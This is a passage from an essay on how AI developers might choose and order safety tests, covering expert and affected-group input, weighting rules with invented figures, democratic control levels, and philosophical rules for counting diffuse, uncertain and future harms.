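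Even a summary can occasionally be dangerous. An attacker who read that a model refuses to help with one class of toxins but not another would know where to start. The developer could withhold such a result from the panel until it had fixed the weakness, though this would not help if people had already downloaded the model. The same precaution would make sense for the wording of requests that get past a deepfake filter. But if nobody has tested for deepfakes at all, these risks don't justify hiding that from victims.

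### Splitting the question

As a compromise, experts could judge how likely a harm is and whether a test is feasible, while affected people judge how severe it would be. The UN's severity rule for business already relies on victims for part of the evidence. Cancer Council NSW divides judgement in a similar way when it funds medical research. Under its *CCNSW Consumer Review Guidelines 2025* (2024), a panel of trained consumers scores funding applications on five criteria that matter to consumers. Panel members do not see the full scientific application, the scientists' assessment or the ranking, so the experts' opinion of a project can't sway them.

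If experts alone judge severity, they may miss part of the harm. *Addressing Terror in Homeland Security Policy* (Lundberg, 2019) argues that risk analyses often treat terrorism as a minor concern because they leave out one of its main consequences, terror itself. Similarly, an evaluator who counts only published sexual deepfakes would miss the harm to a woman who stops posting photographs because she fears becoming a target.

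The main objection to this division of labour, found in *Understanding Risk*, is that facts and values do not separate so neatly. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths in US coal mines fell sharply per million tons of coal but rose slightly per thousand employees. Both figures were accurate. The National Academies quote an earlier analysis that considers deaths per ton more appropriate for the nation, which needs a certain amount of coal, and deaths per employee more relevant to a labour leader. An expert who reports only one of these figures has already favoured one of these perspectives, perhaps without noticing.

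An evaluator of deepfakes faces the same choice. Suppose a developer halves the failure rate, meaning the share of requests that produce a sexual deepfake, while the number of requests triples. The number of deepfakes then rises by 50%. The developer could truthfully tell women that the failure rate has improved, even though they are more likely than before to appear in a deepfake. If experts had chosen the failure rate as the measure before consulting anyone, the women could say how severe a deepfake is but could not object to the measure.

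Affected people may also object to the question itself. In Chester, an industrial city in Pennsylvania with many low-income African American residents, the state's environmental agency proposed to estimate the extra health risk from a planned soil decontamination plant. Community representatives replied that the city already had two oil refineries, a waste incinerator and other hazardous sites. The regional office of the US Environmental Protection Agency then agreed to study the combined risk. Nobody had found an error in the state's method, but it would have measured only the added risk, which mattered less to the residents than the combined risk. OpenAI's "net new" criterion is similar because it counts only what a model adds to older tools, while a woman whose photographs are online is exposed to all the tools together.

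The National Academies conclude that analysis and public involvement should not be separate, sequential steps. This is a convincing objection to having experts deliver finished estimates and affected people only rate the severity of the estimated harms. But not everyone has to take part in every task. Once people have agreed to count the women depicted, the correct count does not depend on anyone's values, and trained researchers are more likely to get it right. Affected people could therefore help choose the measure, leave the counting to specialists, and then help interpret the result.

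That would take more time than a strict division. *Understanding Risk* recommends extensive consultation only for a few contested decisions, and relatively little effort for most others. Its case also rests largely on examples, and the National Academies acknowledge that nobody had carefully evaluated many of them and that parts of the process lacked a clear definition of success.

### Four rules and one invented case

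This table uses invented figures to show how ways of combining judgements differ. A group of experts and a group of affected people each give three harms a score out of 10 for how urgently the harm needs a test. The evaluation team has ten weeks, but running all three tests would take eleven.

| Harm | Experts' score | Affected group's score | Weeks to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | 9 | 5 | 6 |
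| Sexual deepfakes | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Overreliance on AI | 5 | 7 | 4 |

**Weighted averaging.** The team gives the affected group a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and gives the experts the rest. Each harm's combined score is (1 − *w*) × the experts' score + *w* × the group's score, which simplifies to:

- Help with weapons: 9 − 4*w*
- Sexual deepfakes: 4 + 5*w*
- Overreliance: 5 + 2*w*

As *w* increases, deepfakes tie with overreliance when 4 + 5*w* = 5 + 2*w*, so *w* = 1/3, and with weapons help when 4 + 5*w* = 9 − 4*w*, so *w* = 5/9. Overreliance ties with weapons help when 5 + 2*w* = 9 − 4*w*, so *w* = 2/3. The team then works down the list until the next test doesn't fit into the ten weeks.

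| Weight on the affected group | Order of priority | Tests that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Weapons, overreliance, deepfakes | Weapons, overreliance |
| 1/3 to 5/9 | Weapons, deepfakes, overreliance | Weapons, deepfakes |
| 5/9 to 2/3 | Deepfakes, weapons, overreliance | Deepfakes, weapons |
| Above 2/3 | Deepfakes, overreliance, weapons | Deepfakes, overreliance |

At any weight between 1/3 and 2/3, the team runs the same two tests because the deepfake test is so short, so people who disagree about the exact weight may still agree about which tests to run. Above 2/3, the team drops the weapons test, so giving one affected group complete control could leave everyone else exposed.

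The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, a US research funder, has patients and other stakeholders rate applications alongside scientists. In *Scientist, Patient, and Stakeholder Roles in Research Application Review*, Forsythe, Frank and colleagues set out to measure how each group's ratings related to final scores and funding decisions. AI evaluators who combine scores from experts and affected people would need a similar check, since a group's formal weight may differ from its actual influence.

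Such a difference can arise because groups use the scale differently. In the invented case, the experts' scores vary more than the affected group's, which gives the experts some extra influence. With equal weights, weapons help leads deepfakes by 7 to 6.5. To remove the extra influence, a statistician might standardise the scores by subtracting each group's average and dividing by how widely its scores vary. This seemingly routine step would put deepfakes first, by 0.15 to 0.08.

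The National Academies warn that any method that reduces risk to a single number can have this problem. Such methods can clarify a trade-off, but they contain value choices that participants may not be able to see. The committee wanted affected people to understand those choices and be able to ask for different versions of the analysis. Evaluators could follow this advice by showing both groups the results with several weights, with and without standardising.

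Averaging also gives each group a reason to exaggerate. If the affected group lowered its score for weapons help from 5 to 1, the equally weighted average for weapons help would drop to 5, moving it from first place to last, behind deepfakes at 6.5 and overreliance at 6. The experts could push deepfakes down in the same way.

**Division of labour.** The scores in the table don't work for this rule because each one mixes likelihood with severity. Experts would hardly rate the likelihood of deepfakes at only 4 after Grok had produced so many, and few people would rate the severity of mass death at 5. The team would have to ask again, with separate questions about likelihood and severity.

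Suppose the experts then estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model helps someone start an epidemic that kills a million people, and are certain that an image generator will be used to make deepfakes of a million women. The epidemic risk amounts to 1,000 deaths on average, so the two harms are equally serious if one death is as bad as 1,000 women suffering this abuse. Weapons help ranks first if the affected group thinks a death is worse than that, and deepfakes rank first if it thinks a death is less bad. The rank of overreliance depends on how the experts and the group answered the same questions about it.

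As this example shows, the rule requires affected people to make a difficult comparison. A victim knows what the abuse was like, but that does not tell her how many cases are as bad as one death, and she may have a stake in the answer. A group of only deepfake victims would therefore be a poor choice to set this rate. The team could ask victims to describe the harm and then have a broader group make the comparison.

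With a reserved share, the team sets aside part of its time for tests that the affected group chooses. If the share is 10% of ten weeks, the group has one week and spends it on deepfakes. The experts spend six of their nine weeks on weapons help. That leaves three weeks for the overreliance test, which needs four, so they must shorten it or drop it.

Neither group gains by exaggerating, because each controls only its own share of the testing time. But a harm that both groups care about can still go untested. Overreliance is the second choice of both the experts and the affected group, and neither would give up its first choice to test for it. Pooling the leftover time would not be enough here, because a test for overreliance takes four weeks and only three remain after the two first choices. A small share also limits a group to short tests. A group with one week could test for deepfakes,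 but not for overreliance.

The experts could draw up the list of harms to test for, and the affected group could add a harm but not remove one. Suppose the team has ten weeks for testing, and the experts' choices, weapons help and overreliance, fill all ten. If the group then adds deepfakes, the team needs eleven weeks, so the developer has to delay the release by a week or provide more staff.

In this case the right to add does best. All three tests go ahead, which takes one extra week, and deepfake victims can't expose anyone else to an untested danger. They can also use their right without seeing sensitive details about weapons. This right fits what earlier studies suggest about victims, who sometimes notice a missing harm but have no special ability to tell which tests are unnecessary. The disabled contributors to DisaBench had almost the opposite power, since they could in effect veto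 harms that didn't matter to them. That made sense for a list that concerned only disability, but it would be dangerous for a developer's whole list.

The right to add tests would become unworkable without a limit. If twenty groups each added a one-week test, the total testing time would rise from ten weeks to thirty. A developer could cap the additions at, say, two weeks per release and let the groups decide which tests to add. The rule would then resemble a reserved share, except that the developer would provide extra time instead of taking it from the experts' tests. This advantage could disappear if the developer cut the experts' time the following year to make room for expected additions, so the published plan would have to state the experts' time separately.

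A developer could also comply by running ten easy prompts and declaring the test complete. The group that added the harm to the list should therefore help decide what counts as a failure, and an outside evaluator should check that the test is thorough enough to detect failures.

### A formula for mixing experts' and lay people's views

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, have built a working version of weighted averaging. It ranks policies, such as requiring publishers to disclose their use of AI, and not safety tests. The harms they considered were political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism resulting from generative AI in the media. Lay people had proposed the policies, and the formula scores each combination of them:

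F = α*M* − β*C* + γ*D*

*M* is how much the policies are expected to reduce the harm. To estimate it, the researchers had a language model rewrite short stories about the harm as if the policies were in force. They measured how far the ratings of severity (weighted 0.65) and of the number of people affected (weighted 0.35) fell. *C* is the cost, which experts rated from 1 to 3 for each policy, or 4 if it was legally or technically impossible. *D* is how much lay people want the policies. They rated their agreement with each policy from 1 to 7 and its priority from 1 to 3, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings. The researchers standardised *M*, *C* and *D* so they could add them together, and the user sets the weights α, β and γ.

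For political manipulation alone, there were 31 possible policies, which could be combined in more than two billion ways. The researchers searched these combinations with a genetic algorithm, which starts with random combinations, keeps and recombines those that score well, makes small random changes and repeats. It finds good combinations but not necessarily the best one.

The weights strongly affected which policies were selected. Equal weights typically produced a package of one or two popular and fairly cheap policies. When only harm reduction counted, the average package contained 11 policies. Leaving out cost also removed the experts' ban on impossible policies, and 67% of those runs selected at least one impossible policy. Barnett and colleagues take this as evidence that expert assessment is needed, and for technical impossibilities it clearly is. For example, lay people wanted social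 media companies to label AI-generated posts, but the experts judged that nobody could yet identify all such posts.

Another supposedly impossible policy was for the government to take legal action against news organisations that spread fake news. Lay people rated their agreement with it at 5.8 out of 7. The experts ruled it out because it would interfere with freedom of speech and of the press. Many people would agree with the experts, but this is a judgement about rights that entered the formula as a cost. Any one member of the panel, which consisted of the four researchers themselves, could exclude a policy in this way. This clearly illustrates the problem that *Understanding Risk* describes, that a value judgement can easily pass for a technical one.

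The lay ratings in the formula have a weakness too. Asking people to rate every rewritten story would have taken far too long, so a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, rated them instead. Its ratings followed people's average ratings fairly well, with correlations of 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number affected and 0.62 for plausibility. But in the larger of the two sets of human ratings, agreement between people averaged only 0.07, where 1 would be perfect.

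The model was therefore predicting an average that could hide large differences. The researchers found no significant differences by gender, race or age, but they did not compare people who had suffered a harm with people who hadn't. If a small group of victims rated a story as far more severe than everyone else did, the average would barely change. Barnett and colleagues recommend protecting minority preferences and suggest that a later version could prioritize whoever would be worst off.

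An evaluation team could adapt the formula by replacing policies with tests and cost with the number of weeks each test takes, but *M* would be difficult to estimate because a test reduces harm only if it finds a failure and the developer then acts on it. The team would have to guess how likely each is before running the test.

The researchers' earlier work shows that expert selection can bring in a harm that lay people rank lower. For the 2025 study, Barnett and colleagues took the ten harms that lay people rated highest. One researcher, a policy expert, then replaced three of them with others from the top twenty that seemed easier to address through policy. Overreliance on AI was one of the harms added. The same step could just as easily have removed it had it been in the original ten, so a team that makes such changes should publish the original ranking alongside the final one.

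### How much power changes hands

A developer that only reads a survey and one that has to follow a vote can both say that they let the public help choose their tests. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale of "Democracy Levels" for describing such differences. The levels measure how much decision-making power an organisation has handed to a democratic process, which the paper defines by a kind of equality among its participants. The paper's own example is about rules on AI persuasion, and the table applies the levels to safety tests.

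| Level | How a developer would choose its tests |
|---|---|
| L0: Unilateral | It decides alone. |
| L1: Informing | It asks people for advice when it wants to and interprets the answers itself. |
| L2: Specifying | A panel writes a list of tests, which the developer runs unless it uses a veto procedure set out in advance. |
| L3: Binding | The developer has to run the panel's tests unless they are infeasible, for example technically or legally. |
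| L4: Initiating | A binding panel meets automatically under certain conditions, such as before each major release. |
| L5: Governing the process | A system with checks and balances also decides when panels meet and how they work. |

The 2023 vote on AI risks would count as L1, since OpenAI promised to consider the results and reply. Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a model, at about the same level. Anthropic later used one of the resulting clauses to train a released model. To reach L2, Anthropic would have had to set out in advance how it would accept or reject the group's principles.

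Meta's Oversight Board is at L4 when it rules on individual posts, because its decisions are binding and the process is regular, but only at L1 when it advises on broader policy. Ovadya and colleagues add that the Board was not meant to be democratically representative. A level therefore indicates how much power has been transferred, but not whether the right people received it. A panel of randomly chosen adults could make binding decisions without including any victims, and a panel of victims would not represent the public even if its decisions were binding.

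A right to add a harm would be at L3 if the developer had to test for every feasible addition, and at L4 if the right applied automatically before each major release. Either way, it would cover only a small part of the developer's decisions. A reserved share would work similarly. Weighted averaging is harder to place, because the experts and the affected group share every decision, and the weight each group gets matters more than who formally makes the final decision.

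Ovadya and colleagues see a stronger moral case for handing a decision to a democratic process when it imposes costs or benefits on third parties, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense of the process. They do not claim that more democratic control is always better. Sexual deepfakes and help with biological weapons both meet all three conditions, so the moral case can't explain why affected people should have more control over one than the other. The explanation has to come from practical differences in what people know, what they can safely see, and how easily they could make a disastrous mistake.

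Ovadya and colleagues accept that non-experts should not decide technical matters, just as nobody wants a diagnosis from someone without medical training. But they argue that many decisions about AI depend heavily on values, and that citizens' assemblies have handled similarly complex subjects after learning from experts. They also warn that an organisation can bind itself to a bad decision if it hands over power before participants are well informed. That risk is much greater for a panel that can cancel a weapons test than for one that can only add a test for deepfakes.

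One organisation can use different levels for different decisions. A developer could keep its choice of weapons tests at L1, with public advice on how much risk to accept, and give affected people a binding right to add tests for everyday harms. Ovadya and colleagues note that a binding arrangement can also have a time limit, such as two years. At the end of such a trial, the developer could publish how many of the added tests found a failure that its own list would have missed, and how many weeks the added tests took.

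## How much should a harm count when its victims are spread out or unknown?

A right to add tests does little for people who don't know they are at risk. This is usually the case with diffuse harms, which come in at least four kinds. A shopping assistant that steers every user towards slightly more expensive products costs each of them very little, but the total is large. A medical chatbot may make a fatal mistake for one user in a million, and nobody can tell beforehand who will die. Convincing fake videos damage the public's trust in evidence. Once people know that such fakes exist, a politician filmed taking a bribe can claim that the recording is AI-made. Finally, if a developer lets anyone download a model, copies may still be in use in 2060 and could harm people who are not yet born.

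*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) draws a related distinction between individual, collective and societal harm, using biased face recognition as an example. If the system wrongly singles out a person because of her skin colour, she suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of what everyone in her position suffers. Smuha argues that the bias also causes societal harm, because everyone, including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. In these terms, the shopping assistant causes collective harm, the chatbot causes individual harm to people nobody can yet name, and fake videos cause societal harm. Future people could suffer any of the three.

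Smuha regards societal harm as additional to the losses of individuals. One could reply that distrust of evidence only matters because it eventually hurts somebody, for example when a court acquits a violent man who then attacks someone else. An evaluator doesn't have to settle this dispute, but should avoid counting the same loss twice, once as harm to the victim and again as damage to the courts.

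### Why consultation tends to miss these harms

Smuha gives three reasons why individuals rarely challenge an AI system in court, and the same reasons apply to consultation. People may not know that a system has harmed them, or may be unable to prove it. They may know but consider the loss too small to pursue. Or they may accept the practice because they benefit from it, even though it harms others. Someone who enjoys making fake videos of politicians, for instance, has no reason to report the damage to trust in evidence. Smuha adds that societal harm often appears late and builds up from many uses by many organisations, so it is hard to trace to any one of them.

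Even people who recognise a small loss have little reason to campaign about it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a campaign for a safety test would cost 400 units of money. If 200 tenants each stand to lose 500, any one of them would gain by paying for the campaign alone. If 50 million shoppers each stand to lose 0.01, the campaign would save them 500,000 in total, but no shopper would gain by contributing more than 0.01. Each would also benefit from the test without paying, so most would leave the campaign to others.

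The same reasoning applies to opponents of a test. A few developers may each lose a lot of money if a regulator requires it, and they can easily coordinate their objections.

Olson's argument has limits. Many people join environmental groups on principle, without expecting to gain much themselves. People with a large stake don't always organise either, since women depicted in sexual deepfakes are often strangers to one another and may not want anyone to know what happened to them. Consulting the public can sometimes reveal a diffuse harm, as the 2023 vote on AI risks did with overreliance, but people could hardly notice an extra 0.01 on their shopping.

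### Do people care more about victims they can picture?

Psychologists have suggested that people may also neglect diffuse harms because of the identifiable-victim effect, the tendency to help a specific person more readily than anonymous people in the same need. To test this, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid people on a Pennsylvania university campus $5 for an unrelated survey, then asked them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl from Mali, and saw her picture. Others read statistics about food shortages affecting millions of Africans.

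In the first experiment, with 121 people, those who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.12 and those who read the statistics gave $1.21. Half the participants had first read a short lesson about the identifiable-victim effect. Setting aside the lesson's effect, the type of appeal explained about 6% of the variation in donations (partial eta squared = .06). Without the lesson, people gave $2.83 for Rokia and $1.17 after reading the statistics. The lesson nearly eliminated this gap by reducing donations for Rokia to $1.36, while donations after reading the statistics stayed about the same, at $1.26.

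In another experiment, 159 people gave an average of $2.38 when the appeal described Rokia, $1.14 when it gave the statistics and $1.43 when it did both. The effect size across the three groups was .07. The remaining two experiments found no overall difference between the types of victim. In one, everyone had read the lesson. In the other, people who did arithmetic beforehand gave less to Rokia than people who answered questions about feelings, but there was no clear difference between the two groups' donations after the statistics.

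Later evidence has been much less favourable. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of .05, which explains about a quarter of one percent of the variation. The effect appeared reliably mainly in narrow circumstances, such as appeals with a photograph of a child in poverty. Maier and colleagues then tried to replicate the experiments by Small and colleagues. FORRT's online record of replications lists the attempt as failed in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*, with an effect size of .000 (95% interval .000 to .003). Maier and colleagues also reanalysed the studies in the 2016 review, correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and their estimate of the average correlation fell to .002.

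Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, reports that a review by Bekkers and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. The effect had failed in field experiments and in a registered report, a study whose design a journal accepts before the results are known. The review had not yet been peer-reviewed.

Evidence is mixed on whether people help less as the number of victims grows. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 people, found that larger groups of victims tended to receive less help. But *The elusive power of the individual victim* found no difference between charitable appeals that featured one victim and those that featured many.

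These experiments measured gifts to charity, which is a different task from choosing safety tests. Still, the effect was so close to zero that evaluators should not assume a vivid story will make a panel forget everyone else. A more likely problem is that nobody on the panel knows about the diffuse harm. Individual cases can also influence companies for reasons other than sympathy for a named victim. The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, for example, presented OpenAI with allegations about how its product had behaved and exposed it to legal risk.

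### Three invented harms

Suppose an evaluation team knows about three harms and can test for only one of them first. The tests cost the same and would be equally effective. All the figures are invented:

- **Harm X:** a letting agency's AI system wrongly keeps 500 from each of 200 tenants, and the agency knows which tenants are due to move out.
- **Harm Y:** a shopping assistant costs each of its 50 million users 0.01.
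- **Harm Z:** there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model helps criminals attack a payment network, which would cost each of its 10 million customers 500.

X causes a total loss of 100,000 (200 people losing 500 each), and Y causes a total loss of 500,000 (50 million people losing 0.01 each). An attack in Z would cause a loss of 5 billion, but its chance of happening is 1 in 10,000, so the expected loss is also 500,000. The team could compare these totals directly. It could also square each person's loss before adding them up, which gives large losses extra weight, or ignore any individual loss below 0.1.

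| Rule | X | Y | Z | Order of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add every loss | 100,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | Y and Z tie, then X |
| Square each loss, then add | 50 million | 5,000 | 250 million | Z, X, Y |
| Ignore losses below 0.1, then add | 100,000 | 0 | 500,000 | Z, X; Y drops out |

Each rule reflects an ethical position, so a team that picks one for convenience has still taken a side.

### Adding up every loss

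The case for adding up every loss is that it treats everyone equally. Losing a given sum counts the same for a shopper as for a tenant, whether or not anyone knows who the victim is. The rule also protects people against Olson's problem, since 50 million shoppers count in full even if none of them complains. Of the three rules, only this one would put the shopping assistant ahead of the letting agency.

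That result is also the rule's main weakness. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a man named Jones trapped under equipment at a television station, suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for many viewers. If small losses add up without limit, enough viewers would justify leaving him there until the match ends. Most people find that conclusion unacceptable.

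Someone who favours adding can reply that the team should add up lost wellbeing instead of lost money. A tenant who loses 500 may miss a rent payment, while a shopper who loses 0.01 won't notice, so the tenant's loss of wellbeing is probably more than 50,000 times as large. Squaring the financial losses is one crude way to allow for this. Another reason to square losses is the belief that the same benefit matters more when it goes to someone who has suffered badly.

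Squaring is an arbitrary choice, but a much milder adjustment would also put the tenants ahead of the shoppers. Squaring raises each loss to the power of 2 before adding, and X overtakes Y at a power of about 1.15. This reply works less well for Jones, because with enough viewers even tiny losses of wellbeing would add up to more than his.

Adding also makes the order depend on probabilities nobody knows well. If the chance of the attack is 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, the expected loss from Z falls to 50,000, half that of X. Experts who have never seen such an attack could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The team should therefore publish the range of probabilities over which Z stays ahead (here, anything above 1 in 50,000).

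### Leaving out trivial losses

Scanlon's own theory, contractualism, does not let people pool their complaints. Roughly, an action is wrong if every principle that permits it is one that someone could reasonably reject, and each person may object only on her own behalf. Jones can object to an hour of electric shocks, while each viewer can object only to missing part of a match, and a million such objections are no stronger than one. If testers ordered their tests this way, a tenant's complaint about losing 500 would come before any shopper's complaint about losing 0.01.

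A strict ban on pooling creates the opposite problem. If one person will lose both legs and a million people will each lose one, it seems wrong to save the one person just because her loss is the largest. In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve proposes a compromise in which claims add up only if they are strong enough to be relevant to the strongest competing claim. To test relevance, he asks whether someone with the weaker claim could permissibly put her own interest before a stranger's much larger one. People may be allowed to save their own leg instead of a stranger's life, but not to let the stranger die to avoid a sore throat.

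The table's cutoff of 0.1 simplifies this idea. It is stricter than Voorhoeve's version because losses below 0.1 never count, even when no more serious loss competes with them. Under his version, a team that had already tested for X and Z would still have a reason to test for Y. His version seems clearly better for safety evaluations, where teams usually have to decide which test to run first, and the harm they rank last may still deserve a test.

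Any cutoff makes the ranking sensitive to small errors. If the assistant harms each user by 0.099, Y counts for nothing, but at 0.101 it counts for 5,050,000, more than ten times as much as Z. An evaluator could hardly measure the harm precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

The result also depends on what the team counts as one loss. If the assistant takes 0.01 on each of the 100 small purchases that a restaurant's buyer makes a day, the buyer loses 365 in a year. A team that looked at each purchase separately would ignore all of it. Losses can also add up when different companies' products each take a little from the same people, which is the kind of accumulation Smuha describes. Before applying a cutoff, the team should add up what each person loses over time and across similar products.

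Voorhoeve's relative version raises a further difficulty for anyone who wants a ranked list. Suppose a loss counts only if it is at least a hundredth of the largest loss competing with it, and consider three new harms:

| Harm | People affected | Loss to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| B | 200 | 100 | 20,000 |
| C | 50,000 | 1 | 50,000 |

Suppose evaluators add up losses across victims, but count smaller losses against larger ones only when they are close enough in size. This rule can give inconsistent priorities for three harms, A, B and C, if B affects more people than A but harms each of them less, and C affects more people still but harms each even less. B takes priority over A because its individual losses are just large enough to count against A's and add up to more. C takes priority over B for the same reason. But C's individual losses are too small to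 count against A's, so A takes priority over C. No order of testing fits all three comparisons.

The team could measure every loss against the largest one on the whole list. B would then rank first and A second, and C would not count at all. But if another laboratory tests for A and the team removes it from the list, C moves ahead of B, although neither harm has changed. Voorhoeve accepts that the right choice can depend on the other options in this way. A team that follows him should recalculate the whole list whenever it adds or removes a harm.

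Rules based on each person's loss also work poorly when the damage is to something shared. A voter may lose almost nothing when trust in video evidence declines a little, so a minimum-loss cutoff would exclude that harm even if the decline eventually made fraud much harder to prosecute. The team could count the estimated later losses to fraud victims, or assess the damage to the courts as a separate item. It should not record the harm as zero just because no single voter loses much.

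### Prospects beforehand or victims afterwards?

So far, the calculations have treated each of Z's possible victims as someone who loses 500 if the attack happens. The team could instead consider each customer's prospects today. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 500, so her expected loss is 0.05. Philosophers call this the *ex ante* view, on which a risk is judged by each person's prospects beforehand. On the *ex post* view, it is judged by how people fare in the end. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* explains that contractualists disagree about which view people should use when they object to a principle.

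The table applies the same three rules to each person's expected loss, assuming that the 200 tenants will certainly lose their money unless someone intervenes.

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Order of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add every expected loss | 100,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | Y and Z tie, then X |
| Square each expected loss, then add | 50 million | 5,000 | 25,000 | X, Z, Y |
| Ignore expected losses below 0.1, then add | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | X; Y and Z drop out |

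Simple addition gives the same result as before. Under the other two rules, X moves from second place to first, and the cutoff now removes the possible attack on 10 million people. Members of a team can agree to ignore trivial losses and still disagree completely about Z, because they have not decided whether a small chance of a large loss is trivial.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends a version of the ex ante view. In one example, a virus will kill a million children unless doctors choose one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. About 1,000 children will almost certainly die if the doctors choose the second vaccine, but Frick thinks they can justify the choice to every child because it gives each better prospects. The answer would change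 if the doctors knew which 1,000 children would die, because those children would have much stronger grounds to object.

The example shows the appeal of the ex ante view, which explains why it is permissible to drive cars and build bridges even though both will kill somebody. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope (2012)* describes a dilemma for contractualists. If people can object based on actual outcomes, the risks in most public policies become difficult to justify. But if they can object only to their prospects, it is unclear how contractualism differs from the cost-benefit calculations it was meant to replace.

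A medical chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will probably contribute to someone's death, however well its developer tests it. If that one death outweighed any number of smaller benefits, nobody could justify releasing such a chatbot, even one that saved thousands of lives. On the ex ante view, which considers each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed, a developer could justify the chatbot to each user as long as it improved that user's chances of good health. The developer of an image generator could not give this justification to a woman whose photograph a stranger uploads, because the generator does not improve her prospects.

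A serious weakness of using the ex ante view to order tests is that the result depends on what the team knows about the victims. Suppose the letting agency's system will still take 500 from each of 200 tenants, but nobody knows which of 10 million tenants they will be. Each tenant's expected loss is now 0.01, the same as a shopper's. The cutoff would remove X from the list, even though the same number of people would lose the same amount of money. A developer could make its products look safer by never finding out who was at risk.

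A defender of the ex ante view could reply that the developer owes everyone a reasonable effort to find out who would be harmed. That would help when finding out is easy, as when there is a list of tenants who are moving out, but not when who is harmed depends on chance or on what a criminal decides next year.

*Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them* (Ossenkopp, 2026) criticises a theory, close to the one in the last row of the table, that adds up complaints about expected losses but counts only those that are strong enough. The title refers to cases where people's fates are linked. Z is a simple example of a linked risk, because either all 10 million customers lose money or none do. In a fraud where each customer separately had a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 500, about 1,000 would lose money, and their bank could probably compensate them. The bank might collapse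 if it had to compensate all 10 million.

None of the six calculations in the two tables distinguishes the fraud from the attack, because each person's possible loss and its probability are the same in both. Frontier safety frameworks are better at distinguishing them because they start from the size of the whole event. If a team believes a single disaster is worse than the same expected losses spread over many years, it needs to give the disaster extra weight explicitly.

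### When most victims are outside the high-risk group

The disagreement about prospects also affects whom evaluators should protect first. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that many people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few at high risk. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John, 2014) describes the resulting conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk.

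Suppose 1,000 people with a rare illness each have a 10% chance of serious injury from a chatbot's advice about their medicine, while 10 million other users each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of an equally serious injury from its advice about common painkillers. The expected number of victims is 100 among the patients and 1,000 among the other users. Consultation would favour testing the advice about the rare illness, because the patients can be invited through their clinic and have good reason to attend. The ex ante view would favour the same test, because each patient faces 1,000 times the risk that another user does. Adding up the expected injuries would favour testing the advice about painkillers.

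John argues that ex ante contractualism matches people's intuitions in many cases like this, but that it may be impossible to make it fit all of them. He concludes that it identifies considerations any ethics of risk should include, even if it can't provide a complete one. It is sensible for safety evaluators to ask whether a short test could protect the patients without displacing the larger one. If it can't, the 900 additional injuries are a strong reason to test the painkiller advice first, and someone should tell the patients why.

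*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view also cannot explain why victims of a risky but beneficial practice should receive reasonable compensation for the harm they suffer. If the risk was acceptable to everyone beforehand, it is hard to see what complaint the unlucky ones have later. A similar difficulty arises when a chatbot injures its first user. Her injury may add little to the estimated risk, but most people would think the developer now owes her something, which might include a test for that failure.

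These arguments apply differently to setting release thresholds and to choosing the order of tests. When a developer sets the threshold for releasing a product, each person's prospects matter a great deal because they help show whether the developer can justify the risk to that person. Evaluators order tests to prevent as many serious injuries as possible in the time available, so it makes more sense for them to count the people likely to become victims, whether or not anyone can name them. *Identified versus Statistical Lives*, a 2015 collection edited by Glenn Cohen, Norman Daniels and Nir Eyal, includes arguments for and against giving identified people priority.

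### People who are not yet born

When a harm would affect future people, the team must also decide whether a loss counts for less because it happens later. Economists often discount future money, partly because money invested now will grow. Suppose Z's attack would happen in 50 years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, its expected loss of 500,000 would count as about 114,000 today, still slightly more than X's 100,000, so the team would test for Z. At 4% it would count as about 70,000, so the team would test for X instead.

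A discount rate is a reasonable way to compare investments, but a poor reason to care less about an injury. A person who dies in 2076 loses as much as one who dies this year. It is more reasonable to give some distant harms less weight because the system may no longer be in use or better defences may exist by then. The team can include these uncertainties in its estimate of the harm's probability, where others can challenge them, instead of hiding them in a discount rate.

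The ex ante view has a deeper difficulty with future people. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that large changes in society affect who meets whom and therefore which children are born. If releasing a powerful model changes the next fifty years enough, many people alive in 2076 would never have existed without it. It is hard to say that the release worsened their prospects, even if it left them in danger. Adding up losses avoids this difficulty, since a team can count the injuries in each possible future without knowing who will suffer them.

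An evaluation team can give future people full weight and still postpone some of the tests done on their behalf. If a harm will appear in 2060 and a test in 2040 would still prevent it, the team can use its time now for something more urgent. But the team can't postpone the test if the developer is about to publish a model for anyone to download, because nobody could recall the copies if a later test found the harm.

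## Who can speak for victims who cannot be asked, and how can their harms be tested?

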